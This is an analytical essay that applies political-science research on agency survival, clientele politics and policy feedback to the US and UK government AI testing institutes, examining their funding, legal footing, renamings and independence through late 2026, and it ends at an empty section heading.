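# Clientele Support and Policy Feedback: How Government Programs Gain Defenders, and What This Means for AI Safety Institutes

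## What makes a government program last, and what the AI institutes are

Clientele support is the political backing that a government agency gets from the people and firms that benefit from its work. It is one form of policy feedback, the process by which a policy, once in force, changes the interests, resources and beliefs that shape later politics. Political scientists use both ideas to explain why some government programs outlive the politicians who created them while others end at the next change of government. The ideas also bear on two small public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the British UK AISI and an American institute that has had three names and is called CAISI throughout this report. Both date from 2023, and companies take part in their tests voluntarily.

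Government programs targeted for elimination can fare very differently. In 1994 congressional Republicans campaigned on a promise to cut government, including three science agencies in the Interior Department. After winning a majority, they abolished the Bureau of Mines in 1995, along with its staff and most of its functions. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, the third target, continued as it had since 1879. Lewis (2002), *The Politics of Agency Termination*, opens with this episode and then counts how often American agencies are terminated. Republicans had also vowed many times to abolish the Departments of Education and Energy, but both still existed when The Wilson Quarterly summarized Lewis's study in *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

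### How often agencies end

Scholars long believed that government agencies hardly ever end. The study that did most to support that view, published by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman in 1976, looked at 421 agencies and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis points out that Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so his sample missed any agency that began and ended between those years.

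Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which has an appendix of abolished agencies. He found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He reports this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in *The Wilson Quarterly*.

He then estimated which factors affected the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends at a given age if it has survived until then. In his model, each factor multiplies that risk by *e* raised to the factor's coefficient. Having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created has a coefficient of 0.52, which multiplies the risk by about 1.7. Control of Congress and the White House by one party roughly doubles the risk, since an agency's supporters are more likely to control one of the branches under divided government. Creation by statute has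 a coefficient of −0.73, so agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive decision. Lewis explains that ending a statutory agency takes another law, and that such an agency is better placed to win over the legislators on the committees that oversee and fund it.

Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians keep many agencies they dislike because abolishing an agency is irreversible and replacing it with another is costly.

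Lewis writes that the coalition behind a new agency goes on protecting it and seeking money for it, but his model has no variable for an agency's beneficiaries or how well organized they are. He therefore can't estimate how much supporters outside government help an agency, though he does find that it is in danger when its opponents hold power.

### Four things a program can keep or lose

Lewis counts an agency as dead if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name, or moved whole into a larger one, counts as alive. These rules are sensible for a count, but they don't show how much of an agency's work survives. The abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 counts as a death in the data, although Congress created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out its remaining functions.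 An agency can also count as alive when it has kept its name and lost nearly everything else.

Durability, then, means that a program keeps four things over time:

- Legal existence: some statute, order or ministerial decision still provides for the body.
- Budget: money still arrives, and enough of it to do the work.
- Mission: the staff still do the job that the founders gave them.
- Independence: the staff can reach and publish a finding that politicians, or the firms under examination, would rather not see.

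Some of the four can last when others do not. In the 1950s Ezra Taft Benson, President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and passed its functions to two other services. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and a community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. The functions survived on paper, but the separate unit whose economists had put out the forecasts was gone.

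### Clientele, capture and two kinds of law

Another weakness of the Bureau of Agricultural Economics was that the Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organization, had consistently opposed it. An agency's clientele is the organized people or firms that benefit from its work and have reason to defend it. If a governor proposes to close a state fish hatchery, for example, members of the angling clubs whose rivers it stocks will fill the hearing room. The café owners who sell breakfast to the anglers benefit too, but they are not much of a clientele unless they have an association that writes letters and sends a speaker.

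Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Suppose a city's taxi owners lobby the licensing board until it stops issuing new licences, and passengers wait longer and pay more. The owners may warmly support the board, but that support is not itself capture. Capture requires that the board's decisions shifted against the public interest and that the owners caused the shift, which is much harder to establish than support.

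In the United States, authorization is the law that establishes a program, and appropriation is the separate law that gives it money. A town council might pass an ordinance creating a public library and then vote each spring on the librarian's wages. The library can't open if the council doesn't fund the wages. It could operate without the ordinance, but a later council could then end it by leaving one line out of the budget.

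CAISI is like the second library. Congress gives it about $10 million a year, but no statute sets out its duties. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would change this, and the House Science Committee advanced it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee sets, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. If the bill became law, appropriators would still have to provide the money.

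### The American institute and its three names

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. On November 1, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), assigned the institute to evaluate the most advanced models and to work on testing standards and ways to authenticate AI-generated content. A year later the department counted about 280 members in a consortium on AI safety, but Congress had passed no law creating either the consortium or the institute.

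Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, but the institute stayed open. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. The directive led to the institute's third name, and by early November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

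The 2025 change of name altered the list of duties more than the later one did. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 change removed the authentication of AI-generated content and work on algorithmic discrimination, which Akin had listed among the original tasks. It added the assessment of foreign rivals' systems and a duty to guard against what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

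Whether the mission survived depends on which parts of it one emphasizes. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Obernolte has also said that the institute kept many of the same functions. Both versions did test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which supports their view. But the first institute's remit also covered wider social harms, while the second's covers American competitiveness.

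CAISI provides expert testing before release to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is also officially "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. It signs agreements with developers, evaluates their models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and works with NIST on voluntary standards. For the government, it assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and works on evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen assignments, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Transformer rates its small staff in Washington and San Francisco among the strongest technical teams in the capital.

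Developers work with CAISI "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST, and Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to its staff. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 kept participation voluntary. It asked agencies for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it, and it ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Car safety is handled differently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

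Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give their models to the National Security Agency, so the bill could require testing without strengthening CAISI.

By Lewis's estimates, CAISI's survival looks lucky. It had no statute, its founder's party had lost the White House, and one party held both the presidency and Congress. The last two factors together imply a risk of termination a little over three times that of an agency with a friendly president and a divided government. But Lewis treats every president of the other party as hostile, and Trump's officials were not hostile to CAISI's existence. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that writing it into law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda",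 though he wanted it to concentrate on standards. Lewis's rules also would not count the renaming as a termination, because the agency stayed where it was.

The damage shows in CAISI's mission and independence. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST has still published guidance under CAISI's newest name on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but this is guidance for companies, not a finding about one company's model.

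Control of Congress will soon change, because Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Divided government should lower the risk of outright abolition if Lewis's pattern holds, but it does much less to help an institute whose staff need permission to publish.

### The British institute

Britain already had an AI Safety Institute when the US Commerce Department announced the American one and promised to coordinate with its British counterpart. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, and they could merge or close it without one.

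UK AISI does more for its government than CAISI seems able to. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, he drew on a letter from the institute, which he asked it to publish. It also tests the most powerful models for developers before release. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none that CAISI discovered.

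Money explains part of the difference. UK AISI spends about £66 million a year, according to the Mint opinion column *AI oversight*, and has more than three times CAISI's staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

UK AISI has no more legal power than CAISI. It cannot regulate, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is worded as a request, stating that Burnham "has asked" the companies to be transparent and "is offering" them the institute's evaluations. A developer could refuse without breaking the law.

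Both institutes therefore need goodwill every year from politicians, who can cut their funding, and from companies, which can withhold their models. The companies are also the most likely defenders, since they get the most direct service, and a company that helps keep its own examiner open can ask for something in return. If a hostile president or a cost-cutting minister tried to close one of these institutes, who would fight for it, and what would they want in exchange?

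## Who gains and who pays: Wilson's four kinds of politics

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson had a way to predict who will fight for a public body, which was to ask who gains from its work and who pays for it. He sorted policies by whether people see the benefits as going to a small group or to nearly everyone, and then did the same with the costs. That gives four combinations:

| | Costs spread widely | Costs fall on a few |
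|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

Wilson first tried the idea in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and applied it to business regulation in a 1974 essay. The four names come from *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, and in *Bureaucracy* (1989) he used the same types to describe agencies as well as laws. His student Paul Quirk recalls in The Regulatory Review that Wilson hired him in the summer of 1972 to write short memos on how each major federal regulatory agency began. Wilson didn't tell him why, and Quirk learned the purpose only when he read Wilson's draft. Withholding the purpose guarded against slanted memos, but the cases can't test the scheme because Wilson used them to present it.

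### Why small groups organize

A tax on one industry and a highway that destroys one neighborhood both impose concentrated costs, while general taxation spreads its cost widely. A subsidy or a television license benefits a few, and Social Security benefits many. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) gives these examples from Wilson's 1973 book and adds that intangible gains such as prestige also counted as benefits.

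The economist Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why concentration matters. As Walker (1983) summarizes it, people who share an interest will not organize just because something threatens it, since each of them benefits from the group's work whether or not they contribute.

Suppose a rule is worth *V* to a whole group and lobbying for it costs *C*. A member who gets a fraction *F* of the benefit would pay for all the lobbying alone if *F* × *V* were greater than *C*. If the rule is worth $10 million, the lobbying costs $1 million, and five firms share the benefit equally, each firm gets $2 million and would come out ahead even after paying the whole bill. If ten million shoppers share the same $10 million, each gets a dollar. They would all be better off if they split the bill at ten cents each, but each shopper does better still by keeping the ten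 cents and letting the others pay.

The five firms might also wait for one another, but they can see who is shirking, and each loses a lot by waiting. Large groups need some other inducement, and Olson's answer was to offer things that only members get, such as a journal or cheap insurance. Giberson (2010) points out that writers often cite Olson for the slogan about concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, although his main concern was how groups get people to pay their dues.

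Congress has passed strong laws on clean air, an example that Melnick discusses, although this logic suggests that any legislature would struggle to do so. Each person who breathes the air gains a little, while a relatively small number of companies bear most of the cost. The logic therefore can't be the whole explanation, and one of Wilson's four types covers laws of this kind.

### Four laws and their agencies

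Wilson's example of client politics was airline regulation. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 and gave it control over fares and over which companies could fly between states. The board opposed new airlines and lower fares until the 1970s, according to Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text that draws on a chapter in Wilson's 1980 book. The airlines gained a great deal, while passengers paid higher fares and were not organized. Wilson expected the regulated industry to be such an agency's main supporter. He also expected the agency and the industry to avoid attention, so that the people paying would not organize, and to defend the arrangement as a safety measure if it became controversial.

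An agency can have clients without regulating anyone. Wilson's 1975 essay on bureaucracy gives the Pension Office as an example, which paid benefits to Union veterans after the Civil War. Fraudulent claims were common, and legislators were glad to grant benefits that an administrator might refuse, according to a University of Vermont summary, *James Q. Wilson's "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State" (1975)*.

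Automobile safety is an example of entrepreneurial politics. In the 1960s Congress passed safety laws over the objections of well-organized business groups. Anyone who rode in a car stood to gain, while the manufacturers had to change their products. Such laws usually need a scandal or a disaster, and a politician or campaigner willing to speak for people who aren't organized. In Wilson's account, as Gustavsson reports it, legislators win publicity by attacking an evil, preferably one linked to a named company, and they have little reason to compromise because their support comes from the moral appeal.

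That leaves the new agency in a bad position, because its opponents were organized before the law passed and will stay organized, while its supporters are members of the public who soon turn to other things. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of University of Utah teaching notes based on Wilson, describes entrepreneurial politics as occasional and short-lived, and warns that special interests may recapture the agency once public interest wanes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-safety agency that ABC News compared with CAISI, administers these laws.

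Workplace safety is a case of interest-group politics, since unions want safer workplaces and employers do not want to pay for them. Wilson compared such laws to a contract or charter between two parties. Neither side can dominate the agency for long, and both keep trying to amend the terms, find allies and appeal to the courts. The agency's position therefore depends on the balance between an organized supporter and an organized opponent. Cameron notes that the decline of private-sector unions has changed the politics of workplace safety.

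Wilson used the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, as an example of majoritarian politics. He thought that neither its supporters nor its opponents were a distinct organized group when Congress passed it. An agency that enforces such a law is likely to have few steady supporters or opponents, and must rely on what politicians and its own staff believe about its purpose. But this applies only to the law in general. When the Justice Department sues a particular company, that company has a strong reason to fight, so the politics of enforcing a law can differ from the politics of passing it.

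### Capture as one outcome among several

In 1971 George Stigler put forward the theory that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and many economists of the time agreed. Wilson's 1974 essay compared this "self-interest" theory with the older view that legislators regulate to stop abuses, and asked when each was right. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test capture theory and similar claims, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*.

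The resulting book covered nine regulatory programs, from state electricity regulation to the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Models of Regulation*, DeLong (1982) reports that Wilson found capture much too simple to explain them. A single theory of regulatory politics, Wilson wrote, is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". Under his scheme, an industry can be expected to dominate its agency mainly in client politics, where no organized group opposes it.

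Wilson also thought that officials have motives of their own, and that fear is a strong one. An official at the Food and Drug Administration dreads approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, but has much less to fear from the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. Ridicule is nearly as dangerous to officials. The workplace safety agency got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats, and for a booklet warning farmers that manure is slippery, than for any of its more important decisions. Lobbying by drug companies does not explain the drug official's caution, and employers did not need to capture the safety agency to benefit from its embarrassment.

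Wilson's evidence against capture theory is limited. His nine cases are enough to show that industries do not control every regulator, but they can't show how often industries do. Wilson admitted that he had selected the agencies "by no particular plan", and DeLong thought the chapters too unsystematic to persuade anyone who did not already lean toward Wilson's view. McFarland's *Interest Groups and Theories of Power in America* (published online in 2009) takes Wilson's position further. It treats a three-way contest as normal, with other organized groups challenging producers while agencies act with some autonomy. It rates this model above two rivals but says the model needs more development.

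### What the scheme leaves unsettled

Wilson owed the basic idea to another political scientist, Theodore Lowi, who had argued in 1964 that the type of policy determines the type of politics. Lowi classified policies by how immediate the threat of government force is and whether it applies to what an individual does or to the conditions in which everyone chooses. Traffic law, for example, punishes a particular driver, while an interest rate affects every borrower without the government knowing who they are. Wilson objected that many policies fit two or more of these types. Lowi also thought regulation always leads to bargaining among groups, and Wilson offered car safety as a counterexample. Quirk concludes that Wilson identified the idea that gave Lowi's scheme its explanatory power, and showed that "regulation" covers every possible distribution of costs and benefits.

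Gustavsson thought Wilson had been too quick to discard Lowi. He argued that Lowi asks how government acts on citizens, while Wilson asks who wins or loses from a change, and that a student of politics can use both questions. I think he is right that the questions are different, since a government could replace a voluntary scheme with a compulsory one without changing who gains and who loses.

Gustavsson also asked what baseline Wilson used to measure costs and benefits. Suppose the Swedish parliament debates whether to cut the marginal tax rate on a band of fairly high incomes from 65 to 60 percent. Compared with having no income tax, a 60 percent rate still takes from a few and gives to many, so the politics looks entrepreneurial. But the cut benefits a few at the expense of many when compared with the existing rate, which looks like client politics. Wilson did distinguish new policies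 from amendments to old ones, but the two are hard to tell apart in a country where government is already involved in nearly everything.

"Concentrated" is ambiguous too, because it can mean that a group is small or that its members are easy to identify, and some large groups are easy to identify. Cameron avoids the problem by asking only whether each side has an effective organization. His other reason for this approach is that political struggles themselves decide where costs and benefits fall, so the distribution can't be an independent cause of the politics. But his definition of an organized group includes the ability to reward and punish politicians, so saying that politicians respond to organized groups is nearly circular.

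Some policies fit more than one type. Sweden cut its number of municipalities from 2,500 in 1951 to 277 in 1979, a reform whose costs and benefits mostly spread across the whole population. But part-time local politicians lost their positions, while teachers, doctors and municipal engineers benefited. Policies can also change type. The Utah notes describe AIDS programs that began as client politics and became majoritarian when the public saw the disease as a general threat. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, noted that often nobody knows in advance who will gain and who will bear the costs.

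These objections limit what the scheme can predict, and according to the Utah notes it is not a robust theory of outcomes. Quirk, who has taught the scheme for years, also objects that it ignores whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, and he thinks nothing matters more in a polarized period. Wilson's types are therefore most useful for guessing which groups will get involved, and are a poor guide to which will win.

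### Sorting an AI institute's tasks

Voluntary testing before release comes closest to client politics. Taxpayers fund it, a few frontier developers get expert testing of their models, and developers bear only the costs they accept, because they can decline. The public also gains if a test catches a dangerous flaw, but people rarely hear about prevented harms, so they are unlikely to organize in support of the testing. Someone who gives that public benefit more weight could reasonably call the testing majoritarian.

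Publishing the results would change the politics even if the institute gained no new legal power. A company could lose customers after a report that its model gives useful help to weapon makers, while everyone would benefit from knowing. The institute would then have an organized enemy and a grateful but scattered public, much like the car-safety agency. Reports on Chinese models are less risky, since those companies have little influence in Congress and their American competitors may welcome the findings.

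General security advice, such as NIST's guidance on incidents during training, benefits many people and attracts little opposition but also little strong support. Advice to a defense ministry or an intelligence service benefits a single powerful organization inside the government. UK AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre gives it such a client.

Voluntary standards can produce client politics or interest-group politics, depending on whether the large developers agree on how to measure a model's risks. If they agree, a standard benefits them all. If each wants its own testing method to become the norm, the institute has to choose between organized rivals. Wilson's example of such a conflict was wholesalers and retailers fighting over fair-trade laws.

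Mandatory licensing looks like entrepreneurial politics. A few developers would bear the delays and refusals, and nearly everyone would benefit from safer models. Compulsory reviews, as in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, fit the same category, although that bill would make enemies for the National Security Agency instead of CAISI. But the Civil Aeronautics Board also issued permissions, and the airlines that already had them welcomed this. A license that a large developer could easily afford and a small one could not would protect the large developer from competition. Licensing could then turn into client politics, with small developers and customers paying. The outcome would depend on the terms of the license, and Trump's order of June 2026 rules licensing out for now.

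Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers would gain by facing one set of rules instead of many, and residents of states with stricter laws would lose protections they may not know they have. Pre-emption belongs with interest-group politics rather than client politics because state governments, which are very well organized, would lose too. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, and that many candidates had promised to address data centers and digital surveillance.

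The fight over pre-emption could also draw in CAISI. Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to write CAISI into law, has long argued for federal AI standards. In November 2026 he hoped a bill establishing the institute would pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If Congress added pre-emption to such a bill, state officials who don't object to model testing would have a reason to oppose it.

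The same test of an AI model could be a free service, a published rating or a condition of sale, and the staff running it would have different supporters and opponents in each case.

### Three cents each

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year costs each of the roughly 340 million US residents about three cents. A stamp for a letter of complaint to Congress costs more than twenty times that. Suppose five developers use the testing equally, and its total value to them equals what the government spends on CAISI. Each developer then gets $2 million a year in value, nearly 70 million times what a resident pays. By Olson's reasoning, any one of them should be willing to defend the budget alone if that costs less than $2 million a year.

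The $2 million is only an illustration. It is too high in one respect, since part of the budget goes to standards and to foreign models, but it may be too low in another, because government testers can draw on classified knowledge that a company can't buy. Either way, the sum is tiny for a company the size of OpenAI or Google. A developer has far more reason than a taxpayer to speak up for CAISI, but it might not use much of its political influence to defend the institute if a president wanted to close it. OpenAI, at least, has asked for more money and support for CAISI, according to an Associated Press story that the Albanian site 24 Ore summarized in *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*.

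Larger budgets would still cost each person little, so a taxpayers' revolt seems unlikely. The bill that Vedomosti describes would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, five times the figure in the June version, or about 29 cents per resident each year. UK AISI's £66 million comes to a little under £1 per person in Britain.

The label "client politics" depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is that developers see testing as a service. A company that saw it as a delay before release, or as the first step toward licensing, would count it as a cost. The baseline also matters, as it did for Swedish taxes. A voluntary institute gives developers some free expertise compared with no testing at all, and spares them a burden compared with compulsory testing. A developer might therefore defend CAISI mainly to keep something stricter from replacing it.

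The label also assumes that the public stays unorganized. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That is a sign of concern about AI, though there is no reason to think many of those voters had heard of CAISI. An advocacy group could still turn the concern into demands on the institute. CAISI would then have a second set of supporters, who wanted tougher tests than the developers do.

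A further assumption is that clients can protect an agency by influencing Congress. *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation* (Weingast, 1981) explains how. Members of Congress seek seats on the committees that matter to their districts, and those committees influence an agency's budget and appointments. Interest groups help the members win reelection, and the agency serves the groups. Weingast thought this arrangement was stable only while the president took little interest, the courts' precedents were settled, and public opinion and the balance among groups held steady.

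In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the institute. A developer that wanted to protect CAISI's budget or freedom to publish would have to persuade those two men as well as the appropriations committees.

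Finally, Wilson's table is based on people's interests when a policy is proposed, but the resulting program can change those interests. A company that has spent three years building its release schedule around CAISI's tests has more to lose from the institute's closure than it had in 2023.

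## How a program creates its own supporters

When a company comes to depend on a government service because the service exists, its dependence is an example of policy feedback. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider expressed the idea in 1935, when he wrote that "new policies create a new politics", but for decades most others in his field studied policies as results of politics and rarely as causes. By the early 1990s, enough researchers were studying policies as causes that *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) could sort their work by how the feedback operates.

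Pierson found two main kinds of policy feedback. Resource effects come from what a program gives people, such as money, services, legal authority or access to officials, and from the incentives it creates. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from the program, such as who is responsible for a benefit or whether the government thinks they deserve one. Both can change what officials, organized groups and ordinary citizens do. Pierson doubted that a scheme like Wilson's could predict these changes, because one policy has many features that matter politically and its effects depend on the parties and institutions around it.

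### From pensions to a pressure group

The pensions for Union veterans, Wilson's example of an agency with clients, show this process. Congress loosened the rules for getting a pension, which gave veterans a reason to ask for more. They joined the Grand Army of the Republic, the largest veterans' organization, which set up a committee in Washington as it grew to lobby Congress and the Pension Bureau. The bureau had become one of the largest agencies in the federal government, and it also favored expanding pensions. A member of Congress who wanted to cut pensions now had to face organized veterans in his district. The sociologist Theda Skocpol tells this history in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), one of the books that Pierson reviewed, and in her account much of the organizing came after the law.

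A program can also solve the problem Olson described, which is getting people to pay for a group whose work benefits them whether or not they pay. Before Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, the American Association of Retired Persons sold its members health insurance. Medicare left gaps in coverage, so the association began selling policies to fill them. People who joined for the insurance were also supporting a lobby. In Sweden, the government let unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join a union. Bo Rothstein, whose research Pierson cites, found that union membership rose quickly and settled at higher levels in countries where unions ran these funds.

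Groups that government helps to build do not necessarily defend government in general. Olson wrote that "the Farm Bureau was created by the government", and New Deal farm programs then strengthened it by drawing in the better-off farmers. Yet the Farm Bureau opposed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Its members had much more reason to protect their price supports than to protect economists who published unwelcome forecasts.

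### What people learn from a program

Officials learn from programs they have already run. The political scientist Hugh Heclo found that once British and Swedish policymakers had used social insurance for one kind of lost income, they tended to treat it as the natural answer to others. Experience with a program can also turn people against similar ones. Civil War pensions produced a powerful veterans' lobby, but middle-class reformers saw them as a scandal of political patronage, which helped delay general old-age pensions in the United States for decades.

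Ordinary citizens have less time to study policy, so much depends on what they notice. Pierson takes two conditions from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Visibility means that people experience a result that makes them ask about its cause. Traceability means that they can link the result to a government action and then to someone they can reward or blame. A steel producer can see what a tariff does to its profits, but a car buyer who pays for the same tariff would have to know a good deal about trade policy to blame Congress for the price.

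Visibility can also hurt a program. NASA chose a crewed space shuttle over unmanned alternatives, and its supporters hoped the attention paid to each flight would strengthen the space program. When *Challenger* was destroyed, the same attention badly damaged the agency's reputation.

People may also come to see a benefit as theirs by right. President Franklin Roosevelt expected workers who paid a payroll tax toward Social Security, the federal old-age pension, to feel they had earned it. He thought this would make the program impossible to dismantle.

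### Investments that are hard to reverse

People and firms also plan around programs. Pierson calls the result a lock-in effect and counts it among the resource effects, though it can affect people who receive nothing from the government. After the Second World War, American housing and transportation policies encouraged families to buy houses in the suburbs and businesses to follow them. Later politicians had to make energy and school policy for a country whose suburbs were already built.

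The idea comes from the history of technology. Typists kept the QWERTY keyboard after better layouts appeared because everyone else was already using it. The economist Brian Arthur worked out that this is more likely when a technology is expensive to set up and gets easier to use with practice, when each user gains if others choose the same one, and when people pick what they expect to become standard. Douglass North extended the argument to institutions, and Pierson extended it to public policies. Pierson later developed it more fully in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), where he argued that such processes are probably common in politics.

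His main example is the pension reform that President Ronald Reagan could not make. Since 1939 Social Security has paid retired people out of the contributions of current workers. If the country moved to private accounts, one generation would have to pay for its parents' retirement while saving for its own. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind for earnings-related pensions, partly because Conservative and Labour governments alternated in power in the 1960s and 1970s. Margaret Thatcher could therefore shift much of the system toward private provision.

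Firms can become locked in too. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, named hard-to-reverse investments by businesses and consumers as one reason some policies last. Suppose a manufacturer spends $3 million on a laboratory that is useful only for one federal test method, and could resell the equipment for $500,000. Before it built the laboratory, abolishing the method would have cost it nothing. Abolishing the method now would cost it $2.5 million, if the laboratory is worth what the company paid. The company may still dislike the method, but it has a reason to oppose repeal.

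Lock-in is hard to study because it often prevents a fight. If nobody proposes the alternative, researchers have no letters to Congress to count. Pierson thought that they would usually need to compare the case with a place where lock-in had not happened, as he did with Britain.

### Social Security and the GI Bill

The best-known evidence that a program can change its recipients' politics comes from Andrea Campbell's 2003 book on Social Security, *How Policies Make Citizens*. Older Americans went from being the least politically active age group to the most active. Campbell explains in *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (2012) that Social Security contributed in three ways. It gave older people money and the free time of retirement. It made them more interested in politics because their income visibly depended on government. It also gave them a shared identity as recipients, which interest groups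 could use to mobilize them.

Older people differ from younger ones in many other ways, so the rise alone doesn't show that the program caused it. Campbell had two better pieces of evidence. First, the effect was strongest among low-income seniors, who rely most on their Social Security checks. People with higher incomes usually take part in politics more, but poorer seniors were more likely than richer ones to vote, contact officials or give money with Social Security in mind. Second, when politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s, older people sent a surge of letters to elected officials, and no other age group did. The letters helped defeat the cuts.

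This makes it hard to explain the whole pattern by age, wealth or a general rise in political interest. The evidence is still not experimental, though. Nearly every older American receives Social Security, so Campbell could not compare recipients with similar people who did not receive it.

Social Security also had no such defenders at first. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, describe how Congress began collecting the payroll tax in 1937 but put off retirement benefits until 1942. Congress then moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous, yet the program's advocates still worried about its survival in the mid-1940s. Amendments in 1950 finally made it much stronger than old-age assistance, a rival program for the poor that had been paying benefits from the start. Until then, Social Security's own officials did much of the work of protecting it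 from cuts.

Suzanne Mettler surveyed veterans of the Second World War and compared those who had used the education benefits of the GI Bill of 1944 with those who hadn't. The users later took a larger part in politics and civic organizations. Education itself makes people more likely to participate, which is a resource effect. Mettler also found an interpretive effect she called reciprocity, in which veterans felt they owed something to a country that had given them an unexpected chance. Self-interest doesn't explain their participation, since most of the groups they joined had nothing to do with protecting the GI Bill.

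Comparing veterans with other veterans removes the difference between people who served and people who did not, but veterans who chose college may already have been more likely to join clubs and vote. The pattern by family background eases this concern somewhat. Participation rose little among veterans from the richest families, as expected if the program mattered, because they would have gone to college anyway. It rose more among those from middle-income families than among the poorest, for whom the extra schooling was not enough to change participation much. Campbell emphasizes the gains among veterans from lower socioeconomic groups who would otherwise have been unlikely to attend college. Both descriptions can be true if the gains were largest for families just below those that usually sent their sons to college.

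### Lotteries, birthdays and a badly timed cut

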